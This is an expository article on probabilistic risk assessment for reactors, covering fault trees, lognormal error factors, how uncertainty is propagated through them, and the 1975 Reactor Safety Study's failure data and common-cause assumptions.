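# Lognormal error factors and uncertainty propagation in estimates of catastrophic risk

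## Fault trees, event trees and the lognormal error factor

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complicated system will have a serious accident and how much harm the accident would do. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there have been too few reactor meltdowns to do the same for them, and some of the catastrophes that people now worry about have never happened. Estimating the chance of these events requires another method, as well as a way to judge how uncertain the estimate is.

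When there is no record of an accident from which to estimate its probability, analysts using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) break the accident into smaller failures, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the estimates. They express their uncertainty by giving each failure a range instead of a single value, very often a lognormal distribution whose width they state as an "error factor", and then calculate the range of the result. Engineers developed the approach for missiles and reactors, and others have since applied it to the Space Shuttle, particle colliders and, recently, advanced AI.

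Rausand (2005), in *System Reliability Theory*, dates the first fault trees to 1962, when Bell Telephone Laboratories used them to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRA Procedures Guide* (1983), a manual for assessing American nuclear plants, reports that F. R. Farmer brought a similar idea to reactors in the early 1960s, which was to judge a plant's safety by the reliability of the equipment that limits an accident's consequences. The first major application was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

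### What a risk estimate contains

The usual definition of risk comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). Kaplan and Garrick describe a risk analysis as answering three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x), where s is the scenario, p its probability and x the damage. The risk is the set of all the triplets.

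Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certain death of one person have the same product, but hardly anyone would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to keep the full list of scenarios, with the probability and consequences of each, and plot it as a curve showing the probability that damage will reach or exceed each level. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes quantitative risk in much this way, as a probability distribution over outcomes.

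### From an initiating event to a cut set

Analysts draw event trees to find the scenarios. An event tree starts from an initiating event, the disturbance that sets off an accident, and its frequency per year. In an invented example, a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years. The analyst lists the safety functions that should respond, in order, and splits the path at each one into success and failure. The reactor must shut down, and then its emergency cooling must start. If both work, the plant is fine. If shutdown works but cooling fails, the core overheats. If shutdown fails, the analyst assumes that the core overheats whether or not the cooling works. The frequency of each path is the initiating event's frequency multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path.

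That leaves the branch probabilities to find, and "emergency cooling fails" may be as rare as the accident itself. So the analyst draws a fault tree, which starts from the failure (the top event) and works back through its causes until it reaches failures simple enough to estimate (the basic events). In the invented plant, cooling water comes from either of two pumps through one shared valve:

```
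Emergency cooling fails            (top event)
└── OR
    ├── valve sticks shut          (basic event)
    └── AND
        ├── pump A fails           (basic event)
        └── pump B fails           (basic event)
```

The event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen. A cut set is any set of basic events sufficient to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient. The tree above has two minimal cut sets, the valve alone and the two pumps together. The valve plus pump A is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because the valve alone is sufficient. A real plant has far too many combinations to find by eye. *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011) describes the algorithms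 that the US regulator's software uses to find the minimal cut sets and quantify the top event from them.

Suppose the valve sticks once in 10,000 demands and each pump fails once in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Adding the two cut sets gives a probability of 2 in 10,000 for the loss of cooling. With one power loss every ten years, this path would lead to an overheated core about once in 50,000 years. The method's main attraction is that analysts could estimate each of these inputs from the maintenance logs of enough plants, even though no plant has run for 50,000 years.

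Adding the probabilities of the cut sets is called the rare-event approximation. It double-counts the case in which both cut sets occur. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a training text for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the result is always too high, but only by about 10% at most if the total is below 0.1. That error is harmless for pumps and valves, but with two cut sets at 0.6 each, the approximation gives an impossible probability of 1.2.

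Independence is a much bigger assumption. In a common-cause failure, one cause, such as a flood or the same maintenance mistake on each machine, disables several components together. Suppose that one in ten of pump A's failures has a cause that also disables pump B. The chance of losing both is then about 1 in 1,000, ten times the product, and the second pump adds far less safety than the tree implies. Vesely and colleagues warn that if every cut set needs two or more failures, the true values may be much higher than the calculated ones, which are then useful mainly for comparing designs. Analysts also tend to drop cut sets of three or more components because the products are so small, but those products are small because the calculation assumes independence.

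Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about the accident scenarios that the model leaves out. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study argued that the list of possible scenarios is endless, that any analysis is finite, and that the trouble will come from whatever nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This is sound bookkeeping, and TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current textbook, still includes such a category, but the evidence for the estimated frequency is thin. If an unlisted accident has a true frequency of once in 10,000 years, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 years of operation is about 90%. If the true frequency is once in a million years, the chance is 99.9%. A clean record barely distinguishes these two frequencies, so the estimate for "other"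 mostly reflects what the analyst already believed.

Kaplan and Garrick also argue that incompleteness cannot count against building reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. That seems too quick, since the gaps may be larger or more dangerous for some options than for others.

### How likely, and how sure

"One failure in 100 demands" describes how a pump behaves, but not how well anyone knows that figure. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a person's degree of confidence. In their coin example, a person can give the chance of heads on the next toss as one number, but has to give the fraction of heads in 10,000 tosses as a curve, perhaps peaking at a half and spreading out on either side, because the coin may not be fair.

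Risk analysts now usually distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is variation from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Whether the pump starts this time is aleatory. An error factor measures epistemic uncertainty, such as whether the pump's long-run failure rate is 1 in 30 or 1 in 300, and more records would reduce that uncertainty.

The probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of the curve for the coin's possible frequencies of heads. By the same rule, an analyst who has to give one number for the probability that a pump fails on its next demand should give the mean of the distribution for its failure rate rather than the median. The difference between the two is large when the distribution is very lopsided.

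Aven (2010) would also include in any statement of risk the background knowledge, including assumptions, on which the probabilities are based. This is good practice with error factors, because readers can't tell from the number alone whether it came from twenty years of pump records or a hunch.

### The lognormal distribution and its error factor

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Two numbers fix it: the median m, and the standard deviation s of the natural logarithm. In a normal distribution 95% of the probability lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so the 95th percentile of the lognormal is m × exp(1.645 s). The error factor (EF) is the 95th percentile divided by the median:

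EF = exp(1.645 s)

The lognormal distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the 95th percentile divided by the median and the median divided by the 5th percentile both equal the error factor (EF). An EF of 1 would mean that the analyst was certain of the value. If a pump has a median failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and an EF of 10, the 5th percentile is 1 in 10,000 and the 95th is 1 in 100, and the analyst is 90% confident that the true value lies between them.

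The mean lies above the median, because the long upper tail pulls it up:

mean = m × exp(s²/2)

The square matters a great deal. As the error factor grows, the mean runs away from the median:

| Error factor | s | Mean divided by median | Share of the distribution below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 63% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 76% |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 85% |
| 100 | 2.80 | about 50 | 92% |
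| 224 | 3.29 | about 224 | 95% |

The last row marks the threshold at which the mean equals the 95th percentile. This happens when s²/2 = 1.645s, which gives s = 3.29 and an EF of about 224. In any wider distribution, the mean is above the 95th percentile. A few enormous draws from the far tail then determine the mean, and nobody has evidence about that tail.

*Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA paper by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, gives two of the reasons engineers settled on the lognormal distribution. A lognormal quantity, like a failure rate, cannot be negative, and the long right tail allows for the component being much worse than expected. The distribution also suits the way people talk about rare failures. An engineer with no test data may be willing to say "one in a thousand, give or take a factor of ten", which gives a median and an error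 factor. Lognormals are also easy to multiply. The product of independent lognormal quantities is itself lognormal, with the medians multiplied and the squares of s added, so analysts can work out the distribution of a cut set in one line. Two basic events with an EF of 10 each make a cut set with an EF of about 26. Sums of lognormals have no such rule, and a fault tree adds its cut sets together, so analysts usually use Monte Carlo propagation, drawing every input at random and recomputing the tree thousands of times.

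Britton and colleagues work through one of the problems that this convenience hides. A contractor reports a failure rate of 50 per million hours, with no range, and the analyst judges that an EF of 9 is about right. The analyst must then decide whether 50 is the mean or the median. If it is the median, the mean is 122. If it is the mean, the median is about 20, and most of the distribution lies below the contractor's figure. They report that aerospace analysts typically treat such a figure as the mean, often without a strong reason, and recommend treating it as the median instead. In their made-up comparison of two designs, this choice could change which one looked safer.

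Under the second reading, with the mean held fixed, widening the distribution raises the 95th percentile only until the error factor reaches about 15, where the percentile is 3.9 times the mean. Beyond that point the percentile falls, so an analyst who raises the error factor from 15 to 100 out of caution actually lowers the 95th percentile.

People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Britton and colleagues report that when experts try to give 5th and 95th percentiles, their answers tend to be closer to the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. If a lognormal's stated percentiles were actually the 25th and 75th, a stated EF of 3 would mean a true EF of about 15. A stated EF of 10 would mean a true EF of about 275, past the threshold in the table, and the mean would be roughly 340 times the median instead of 2.7 times. Few experts can be that far off about pumps, because they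 can check their estimates against records, but errors this large are hard to rule out where there are no records.

### Probabilities close to 1

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so using one for a probability can produce values above 1. For most reactor components this happens too rarely to notice. With a median of 0.01 and an EF of 10, about one draw in 2,000 exceeds 1. With the same EF and a median of 0.1, the 95th percentile is exactly 1, so 5% of the draws are impossible. At a median of 0.3 nearly a fifth of them are impossible, and at 0.5 the mean is 1.33, which is also impossible.

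Analysts can correct for draws above 1, but the mean then depends on which correction they choose. With a median of 0.1 and an EF of 10, the formula gives a mean of 0.27. Resetting every draw above 1 to 1 lowers the mean to 0.21, and discarding those draws and drawing again lowers it to 0.17. A cleaner remedy is a distribution that only allows values between 0 and 1, such as the beta. In their comparison of designs, Britton and colleagues use a beta distribution for the common-cause input, which might plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, and keep the lognormal for the failure rates.

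## How error factors are carried through a reactor system model

A fault tree calculation multiplies probabilities within each minimal cut set and then adds the results, so the uncertainties in its inputs pass through the same two operations. How each operation affects the uncertainty depends heavily on whether the estimates for different components could all be wrong in the same direction.

### Multiplying error factors

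The squares of s add up when an analyst multiplies independent lognormal quantities. The logarithm of the error factor is just 1.645 times s, so its squares add up too:

ln EF(total) = √[(ln EF₁)² + (ln EF₂)² + ...]

This gives the earlier figure of 26 for two quantities with an EF of 10. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, the square root of 2 × 2.303² is 3.256, and exp(3.256) is about 26. The result is well below 100 because the errors are unrelated, so an overestimate of one quantity often coincides with an underestimate of the other.

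If the two quantities are fully correlated, one is at its 95th percentile whenever the other is, so the logarithms of their error factors add directly and the product has an EF of 100. If the correlation between the logarithms of the quantities is 0.5, the product has an EF of 54.

The gap between the independent and fully correlated cases grows quickly in longer chains. The product of ten independent factors, each with an EF of 3, has an EF of about 32. If the ten factors are fully correlated, the product has an EF of 3^10, or about 59,000.

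### Two pumps and a valve

The cooling system from the earlier example fails if pumps A and B both fail, or if valve C sticks shut. Suppose each pump has a median failure probability of 0.01 with an EF of 10, and the valve has a median of 0.0001 with an EF of 3.

Putting the medians into the tree gives 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001, or 0.0002. This is too low as a single best estimate, because the mean of a lognormal lies above its median. The mean is 0.0266 for each pump and 0.000125 for the valve. If the analyst's uncertainties about the two pumps are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, and the system's mean failure probability is 0.0266 × 0.0266 + 0.000125, or about 0.0008, four times the figure from the medians. *A study of methods for including uncertainty in Seismic PSA* (2018), an Imperial College London thesis, found a similar gap in a real analysis of earthquake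 risk at nuclear plants, where the mean core-melt frequency was about four times higher once the calculation included the uncertainty in the data.

Independence is a strange assumption for two pumps of the same model, though. The analyst probably took both figures from the same maintenance records, and if those records are misleading, they are misleading about both pumps. There is really only one unknown number here, p, which the tree uses twice. For any given p the chance that both pumps fail is p², so the analyst needs the average of p² over all the values that p might have. This follows from the definition of variance:

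Var(p) = E[p²] − E[p]², so E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

E[p]² is 0.0007, as before, and the variance is six times as large, at 0.0043. Their sum, E[p²], is 0.0050, and including the valve, the system's mean is about 0.005. For any lognormal, E[p²] is exp(s²) times the square of the mean. This factor is 7.1 at an EF of 10 but only 1.6 at an EF of 3, so sharing data matters most for components whose failure probabilities are most uncertain.

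To see why in a simpler case, suppose two pumps are the same model, and the analyst thinks it equally likely that the model is good, failing once in 1,000 demands, or bad, failing once in 10. If the quality of each pump were independent, the chance that both were bad would be one in four. Because they are the same model, the chance is one in two, and nearly all the risk of a double failure comes from that case. The probability of a double failure therefore roughly doubles, although each pump is as reliable as before.

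Risk analysts call this state-of-knowledge correlation. Unlike common-cause failure, it requires no physical link between the pumps. If pump A fails, the analyst has evidence that pumps of that model are less reliable, and should raise the estimated failure probability of pump B.

Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, calculates the effects of state-of-knowledge correlation and common-cause failure for real components. For two motor-driven pumps that have to run for 24 hours, squaring the mean failure probability gives a chance of 1.9 in 100 million that both fail. Accounting for the shared data triples this to 5.8 in 100 million. For two emergency diesel generators, whose failure rate is less uncertain, the increase is only about 50%. Adding common-cause failures to the pump calculation raises the chance of losing both to about 9 in a million, roughly 160 times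 the figure with shared data alone. State-of-knowledge correlation can therefore dominate the estimate for a cut set made of separate failures, but may barely change the total in a tree that models common causes.

This correlation still matters for regulation. Deng notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance compares the mean of a plant's estimated risk with the acceptance criteria, and emphasizes the correlation. When inputs are independent, an analyst can find the mean without simulation by putting each input's mean into the tree, but this method underestimates the mean when inputs share data.

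### Monte Carlo propagation

The mean isn't enough for an analyst who also wants the 5th and 95th percentiles of the top event. Monte Carlo propagation finds them by brute force:

1. For each independent input, draw a random number z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and turn it into a probability, m × exp(s z).
2. Where several basic events rest on the same data, use the same z for all of them.
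3. Put the probabilities into the formula for the tree, here A × B + C, and record the result.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Sort the results. Out of 10,000, the 500th smallest estimates the 5th percentile, the 5,000th the median and the 9,500th the 95th percentile. The average of all of them estimates the mean.

Suppose one round draws z = 1 for pump A, −0.5 for pump B and 0.3 for the valve. Their failure probabilities are then 0.041, 0.0050 and 0.00012, and the system's is 0.00032. If the pumps share data, B has to use A's draw, so its probability is also 0.041 and the system's rises to 0.0018. In the US regulator's software, which Smith and colleagues document, the analyst does this by giving basic events the same "correlation class" label. If the analyst forgets the label, the software treats the events as independent.

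With enough draws the results settle down to these values:

| Failure probability of the system | Pumps independently uncertain | Both pumps from the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.00025 | 0.00026 |
| Mean | 0.0008 | 0.005 |
| 95th percentile | 0.0027 | 0.010 |

The decision about shared data changes the mean by a factor of six but barely changes the median, so an analyst who reported only the median would miss its effect.

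Setting every input to its 95th percentile to get the system's 95th percentile is also a mistake. The result is 0.0103, which is nearly four times too high if the pumps are independent, because all three inputs are very unlikely to be that high together. If the pumps share data, the result is about right.

The mean of 0.005 includes impossible values, because about one draw in 2,000 for a pump is a probability above 1. This makes little difference when the pumps are independent, but when they share a draw, the tree squares it and the impossible values supply almost a third of the mean. The regulator's software discards any such value and draws again, which would lower the reported mean to about 0.0036. Smith and colleagues advise against any distribution that puts substantial probability outside the allowed range. Here, redrawing the values outside that range lowers the mean by 30%, even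 though they make up only 0.05% of the distribution.

### How many draws are enough

Random draws can cluster by chance. Latin hypercube sampling reduces this clustering by splitting each input's distribution into slices of equal probability, taking one draw from each slice, and pairing the draws for different inputs at random. With 50 slices, exactly one draw for each input comes from the top 2% of its distribution.

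Smith and colleagues compare simple and Latin hypercube sampling on a system that fails if either of two components fails. Simple sampling with 200 draws gave a 95th percentile of 0.00778, and Latin hypercube sampling with 50 draws gave 0.00782, against an exact value of 0.0079. They conclude that Latin hypercube sampling needs about a quarter as many draws for similar accuracy. The example is an easy test because one input is uniform and the other normal, so neither has a long tail. Even so, the median from the Latin hypercube sample was 5% too high, compared with 2% for simple sampling.

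The tails are the hard part, because few draws land there. Martz, Beckman and colleagues (1983), in *A Comparison of Methods for Uncertainty Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, measured the sampling error on fault trees from a working reactor. The table shows the largest tree, with 259 basic events. Each estimate is a percentage of the one from 10,000 draws, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets:

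| Draws | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 103 (90 to 116) | 93 (74 to 179) |
| 1,000 | 98 (93 to 109) | 84 (78 to 140) |
| 10,000 | 100 (98 to 103) | 100 (95 to 115) |

In another of Martz and colleagues' trees, the 95th percentile was still uncertain by about 6% in either direction after 10,000 draws, and the 99th percentile by 10% or more. These intervals are too wide to support their claim that 10,000 draws give at least three significant digits.

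Deng works out how many draws a given precision would take. For a lognormal with an EF of 3, a 90% confidence interval whose whole width is 2% of the estimate takes about 16,500 draws for the mean and 54,000 for the 95th percentile. With an EF of 10, it takes about 170,000 and 237,000. The number needed for the mean rises steeply after that, because the mean depends so heavily on rare, very large draws. By the same formula, a lognormal with an EF of 100, like the product of the two pumps with shared data, would need nearly 70 million draws for the mean.

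Nobody needs to know a core-melt frequency to within 2%, but extra random draws now take little computing time, so sampling error is the one part of the uncertainty that an analyst can always reduce.

### Doing without simulation

In 1983 computing time was a serious constraint, and several methods avoid most or all of the sampling. The method of moments carries only the mean and variance of each input through the tree. Let C be a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean. De Vasconcelos, Soares and colleagues, in *Treatment of Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, give this rule for an AND gate with two independent inputs:

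1 + C² = (1 + C₁²)(1 + C₂²)

For each pump, 1 + C² is 7.1. Multiplying the two values gives 50, so C for the pair is about 7, which means the pair's standard deviation is about seven times its mean.

For large fault trees, Martz and colleagues used an approximation based on how steeply the top event's probability rises with each input. It omits terms that multiply two variances together, which they believed would make little difference. That is reasonable for the inputs they list for one typical system, where nearly every EF is 3. For two independent pumps with an EF of 10, however, the omitted term is three times as large as all the terms the approximation keeps combined.

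A mean and a variance don't determine any percentiles, so the analyst also has to assume a shape for the output distribution. The Fenton–Wilkinson approximation, which comes from radio engineering, assumes that a sum of lognormals is itself lognormal, with the same mean and variance as the sum. For the pump-and-valve tree with independent pumps, it gives a 95th percentile of 0.0031 instead of the true 0.0027, a median of 0.00014 instead of 0.00025, and a 5th percentile about a tenth of the true value. It fits the upper tail better than the lower one because rare large values dominate the mean and variance. An analyst worried about accidents will usually accept this. The approximation also doesn't reflect the fact that the system can never be more reliable than its valve.

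Wilks's method still uses sampling but needs few runs. If an analyst runs the tree 59 times, the chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The largest result is therefore above the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. With 1,000 runs, the analyst can use roughly the 39th largest result, which gives a tighter limit. The method is designed to overestimate the percentile most of the time. However, the 95% confidence accounts only for sampling error. If every error factor in the tree were too small, the limit would be too low, but the stated confidence would not change.

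### Twelve fault trees from Arkansas Nuclear One

Earlier comparisons had used small fault trees, and Martz and colleagues wanted to know whether such methods would work on real ones. They took twelve trees for the main safety systems at Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1, a pressurised water reactor running since 1974. The trees had between 13 and 259 basic events and covered systems such as high-pressure injection, emergency feedwater and reactor building cooling. Sandia National Laboratories had already supplied a median and an error factor for each basic event.

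Many basic events shared an estimate, so Martz and colleagues sorted events that relied on the same one into "coupling groups" and drew the same percentile for every member of a group. The largest tree had only 38 groups for its 259 events.

They treated the result of 10,000 Monte Carlo draws as the truth and compared the other methods with it. Monte Carlo with 1,000 draws came close, and they judged it the most likely to do best on a randomly chosen tree. Two versions of the method of moments also did well. One assumed that the result had a lognormal distribution, and the other assumed a gamma distribution, which is also right-skewed. Their results were nearly identical except at the 99th percentile, where the lognormal version was often better because of its heavier tail. Assuming a normal or uniform distribution worked less well, even when all the inputs were normal or uniform.

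The other methods did badly. A version of the method of moments based on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, gave limits so wide that Martz and colleagues thought they had little practical value. Another method replaced each input's distribution with five representative values and computed every combination. Nine inputs already give about two million combinations, so they could try it only on the smallest tree, where it understated the 99th percentile. They also tried a bootstrap, which resamples the failure records behind each estimate. It did poorly, but the test was hardly fair, because they didn't have the records and had to reconstruct them from the medians and error factors.

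Martz and colleagues also tested how much the choice of the lognormal mattered by giving the basic events seven different families of distribution in turn, each with the same 5th and 95th percentiles. Lognormal, gamma, log-gamma and log-uniform inputs led to nearly the same 5th and 95th percentiles for the system, though the lognormal gave a generally higher 99th. Normal and uniform inputs gave higher and narrower results, and log-Cauchy inputs gave an extremely heavy upper tail. When they matched the median and 95th percentile instead, in one of the trees, the gamma families gave the lower results, where previously the lognormal had. They concluded that no family is best in general. So if an expert has supplied a believable 5th and 95th percentile, the choice among the usual skewed curves makes little difference to the system's 95th percentile, but much more difference to higher percentiles.

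The study also produced a "quick-and-dirty" rule that needs no sampling once someone has worked out the right percentiles. With lognormal inputs, setting every input to its 63rd percentile estimates the system's median, and setting every input to its 90th percentile estimates the system's 95th. These are typical values for the twelve trees, and the percentile needed for the median ranged from the 54th in the smallest tree to the 65th. In the pump-and-valve tree with independent pumps, it is about the 54th or 55th. The right percentiles depend on how much of the tree shares data, so the rule is safer for a rough check than for a final answer.

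### A benchmark with a nearly exact answer

Newer work avoids the slight circularity of checking Monte Carlo against more Monte Carlo. El-Shanawany, Ardron and Walker (2018), in *Lognormal Approximations of Fault Tree Uncertainty Distributions*, developed a formula for the whole distribution of the top event when the inputs are lognormal. They compared it with Monte Carlo and Wilks's method, and found it a reasonable approximation to the Monte Carlo result. Song and Kim (2022), in *Theoretical approach for uncertainty quantification in probabilistic safety assessment*, reused their example and calculated the distribution by numerical integration, which gives a benchmark that doesn't depend on simulating the tree.

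The example is core damage at a British reactor after a short loss of outside power. This outcome has nine minimal cut sets, and the analysts gave every basic event an EF of 5. Almost three-quarters of the mean comes from one cut set, in which the outside power fails, a common cause disables the batteries, and an operator fails to start the backup generator by hand. By the product rule, the product of three independent factors, each with an EF of 5, has an EF of 16. Adding the other cut sets narrows the distribution a little, so the 95th percentile of the full sum is about 12 times its median.

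The errors relative to the integration were:

| Percentile of core damage frequency | Monte Carlo, a million draws | Fenton–Wilkinson | Wilks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | +0.4% | −25% | +17% |
| 50th | −0.1% | −7% | +11% |
| 95th | +0.9% | +3% | +21% |

All of these errors are small compared with the uncertainty itself, which spans a factor of about 140 from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The Fenton–Wilkinson errors follow the same pattern as in the pump-and-valve tree but are much smaller, because no single input is as uncertain as the pump inputs in that tree. Song and Kim warn that the approximation gets worse with more cut sets and with larger differences in their spread, so this case, with nine cut sets at a uniform EF of 5, may make it look more accurate than it generally is.

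El-Shanawany and colleagues recommend the formula and Wilks's method partly because Monte Carlo takes a lot of computing. That argument is weak for an example this small, since Song and Kim's million draws took three seconds, while their integration took half an hour. El-Shanawany and colleagues also make a better argument for a formula, which is that a plain simulation doesn't readily show which inputs cause most of the uncertainty, so analysts who use one need separate importance measures to find out.

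The benchmark barely tests state-of-knowledge correlation. One cut set contains two backup generators with identical failure probabilities, and Song and Kim treat the uncertainties in those probabilities as independent. Assuming that both probabilities were estimated from the same data would multiply the cut set's mean by 2.6, but it would not visibly change the total, because the cut set contributes only about one part in 5,000.

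### What an accurate calculation leaves open

Accurate propagation is useful because it shows what the analyst's inputs imply, which is hard to guess. Few people would see from the pump-and-valve tree that the mean is four times the figure calculated from the medians, or that it changes by a factor of six depending on where the pump data came from.

Propagating error factors through a model can't establish that the inputs are right. The British benchmark uses the same EF of 5 for the loss of outside power, damaged pump seals and an operator's failure to start a generator by hand, though these probably aren't all known equally well. Numerical integration can find the resulting 95th percentile almost exactly, but it could do the same if every EF were 3 or 20. In the pump-and-valve tree with independent pumps, raising the pumps' EF from 10 to 15, with their medians unchanged, doubles the mean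 from about 0.0008 to 0.0016. A million draws would estimate either mean closely but wouldn't help choose between the two EFs.

The results also depend on the structure of the tree. De Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the same benchmark with the method of moments and got a median about 20% above Song and Kim's, but the two papers disagree about one of the nine cut sets. Song and Kim require both backup generators to fail while running, whereas de Vasconcelos and colleagues list a single generator failure. Requiring only one failure raises the mean by about 12%, which is more than the Monte Carlo error at any percentile in the table. Both teams were copying a published example, whereas a full plant model has thousands of basic events and no published correct structure to check it against.

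El-Shanawany (2016), in *Quantification of uncertainty in probabilistic safety analysis*, uses the term "hidden uncertainties" for those that analysts don't usually model but that could contribute a lot if they did. El-Shanawany examines one example in detail and finds that including it can significantly change the results, even which cut sets rank as most important. A plant that relied on the original ranking might then spend money on the wrong repairs.

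Better inputs have to come from evidence outside the calculation. Martz and colleagues report that, for Arkansas Nuclear One, Sandia took data on maintenance and some components from the plant's logs and relied on human-factors specialists for operator errors. Most of the basic hardware failure rates came from a modified version of the Reactor Safety Study database.

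## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and its reviewers

That database came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. The study tried to calculate how often American nuclear plants would have serious accidents and how much harm the accidents would do. A 1957 government report had estimated how bad such an accident could be, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate the probability.

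The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated nuclear power until 1975, began the study in 1972 to help Congress decide whether to extend the law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led about 50 people for roughly two years. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the agency, asked beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

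The team drew event trees and fault trees for two plants, Surry 1 in Virginia and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, to find the sequences of failures that could melt the reactor core. They then estimated, for each kind of accident, how much radioactive material would escape, where the weather would carry it and how many people it would harm.

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction, or a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. For 100 reactors, the central figure means one core melt every 200 years, with a range from one every 1,000 years to one every 40.

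Operating experience alone could not have supported such a low figure. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true frequency had been 1 in 100 per reactor-year, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing no melts in that time. The study's estimate is 200 times lower than 1 in 100, so nearly all the support for it has to come from the trees and their inputs.

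*Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Erdmann, Fullwood and colleagues, 1977), a report for the electricity industry, summarises the 1974 draft, which gave a slightly higher frequency of 6 in 100,000. One of the draft's more useful results was that large pipe breaks led to core melts only about a tenth as often as other causes did. Small leaks and transients (disturbances that require the reactor to shut down) were more common causes.

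### Turning scattered records into lognormals

The fault trees required failure probabilities for pumps, valves, relays and other components, but nuclear plants had not kept the records needed to estimate them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes how the team gathered figures from the Navy, the Air Force, NASA and general industry as well as from reactors. For each kind of component, the team plotted the figures, judged how much weight each deserved, and chose a range that covered about 90% of them.

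They then treated the ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal. The median is therefore the geometric mean of the two ends, which is the square root of their product, and the error factor is the square root of the upper end divided by the lower. For emergency diesel generators this gives:

| Failure of a diesel generator | Range chosen | Median | Error factor | Range in industrial sources |
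|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to start, per demand | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.03 | 3.2 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Stops while running, per hour | 0.0003 to 0.03 | 0.003 | 10 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |

The team's median failure rate for a running generator is three times the highest industrial figure. The team may have had good reasons to raise it, since their range was for a generator carrying emergency loads, but the median is based more on engineers' judgement than on the industrial records.

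The team deliberately rounded the ends of each range to 1 or 3 times a power of ten, because different sources usually agreed only to within a factor of 10 to 100. The upper end of most ranges was 10 to 100 times the lower end, which gives error factors of about 3 to 10. The team considered this good enough because they wanted the final risk only to the nearest order of magnitude.

Each range also had to cover both real differences between plants and ignorance about the typical failure rate, because the team wanted results for a population of 100 reactors. If the plants differ but their average failure rate is well known, good pumps at one plant roughly offset bad pumps at another, and the total number of accidents is fairly predictable. If nobody knows the average, all 100 plants could be worse than expected at once. A single error factor doesn't distinguish between these cases.

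As a check, the team collected reports from the 17 plants that had operated throughout 1972. Of about 700 failures and anomalies, 303 were relevant to the components in the study. To get the failure rate for a type of component, they divided its number of failures by the product of the number of plants, the estimated average number of such components per plant, and the 8,760 hours in a year. The results were consistent with the chosen ranges, but this was a weak test because many of the ranges spanned a factor of 100.

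### Halfway between independence and dependence

Failure rates for single components are not enough to estimate how often two components will fail together. The team therefore calculated a lower limit by assuming that the failures were independent and an upper limit by assuming that they were closely linked, then took the geometric mean of the two.

Suppose two components each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If one never fails without the other, both fail together once in 1,000 demands, the highest rate possible. The geometric mean of these two limits is √(0.000001 × 0.001), or about 0.00003.

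The estimate is the median of a lognormal distribution whose 5th and 95th percentiles are the two limits. That distribution has an error factor of 32 and a mean of about 0.0003, nine times the estimate. The ordinary average of the two limits is higher still, at 0.0005.

For two components with the same failure probability p, the rule estimates the probability that both fail as p × √p. This implies that the second component fails in a fraction √p of the cases where the first one does. That fraction is 10% for components that fail once in 100 demands, about 3% for one in 1,000 and 1% for one in 10,000. More reliable components may well share fewer causes of failure, but there is no physical reason for the share to follow a square root.

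The team did have some evidence about shared causes. They classed about 10% of the 1972 failures as common-cause failures or as likely to lead to them. In one case, the four sensors for very low water level in a reactor were all out of adjustment, and the same person had calibrated all four. The 10% is a rough count that includes many kinds of event, so it doesn't estimate how often a second pump fails with the first. It shows that shared causes were common, but it doesn't support the geometric mean in particular.

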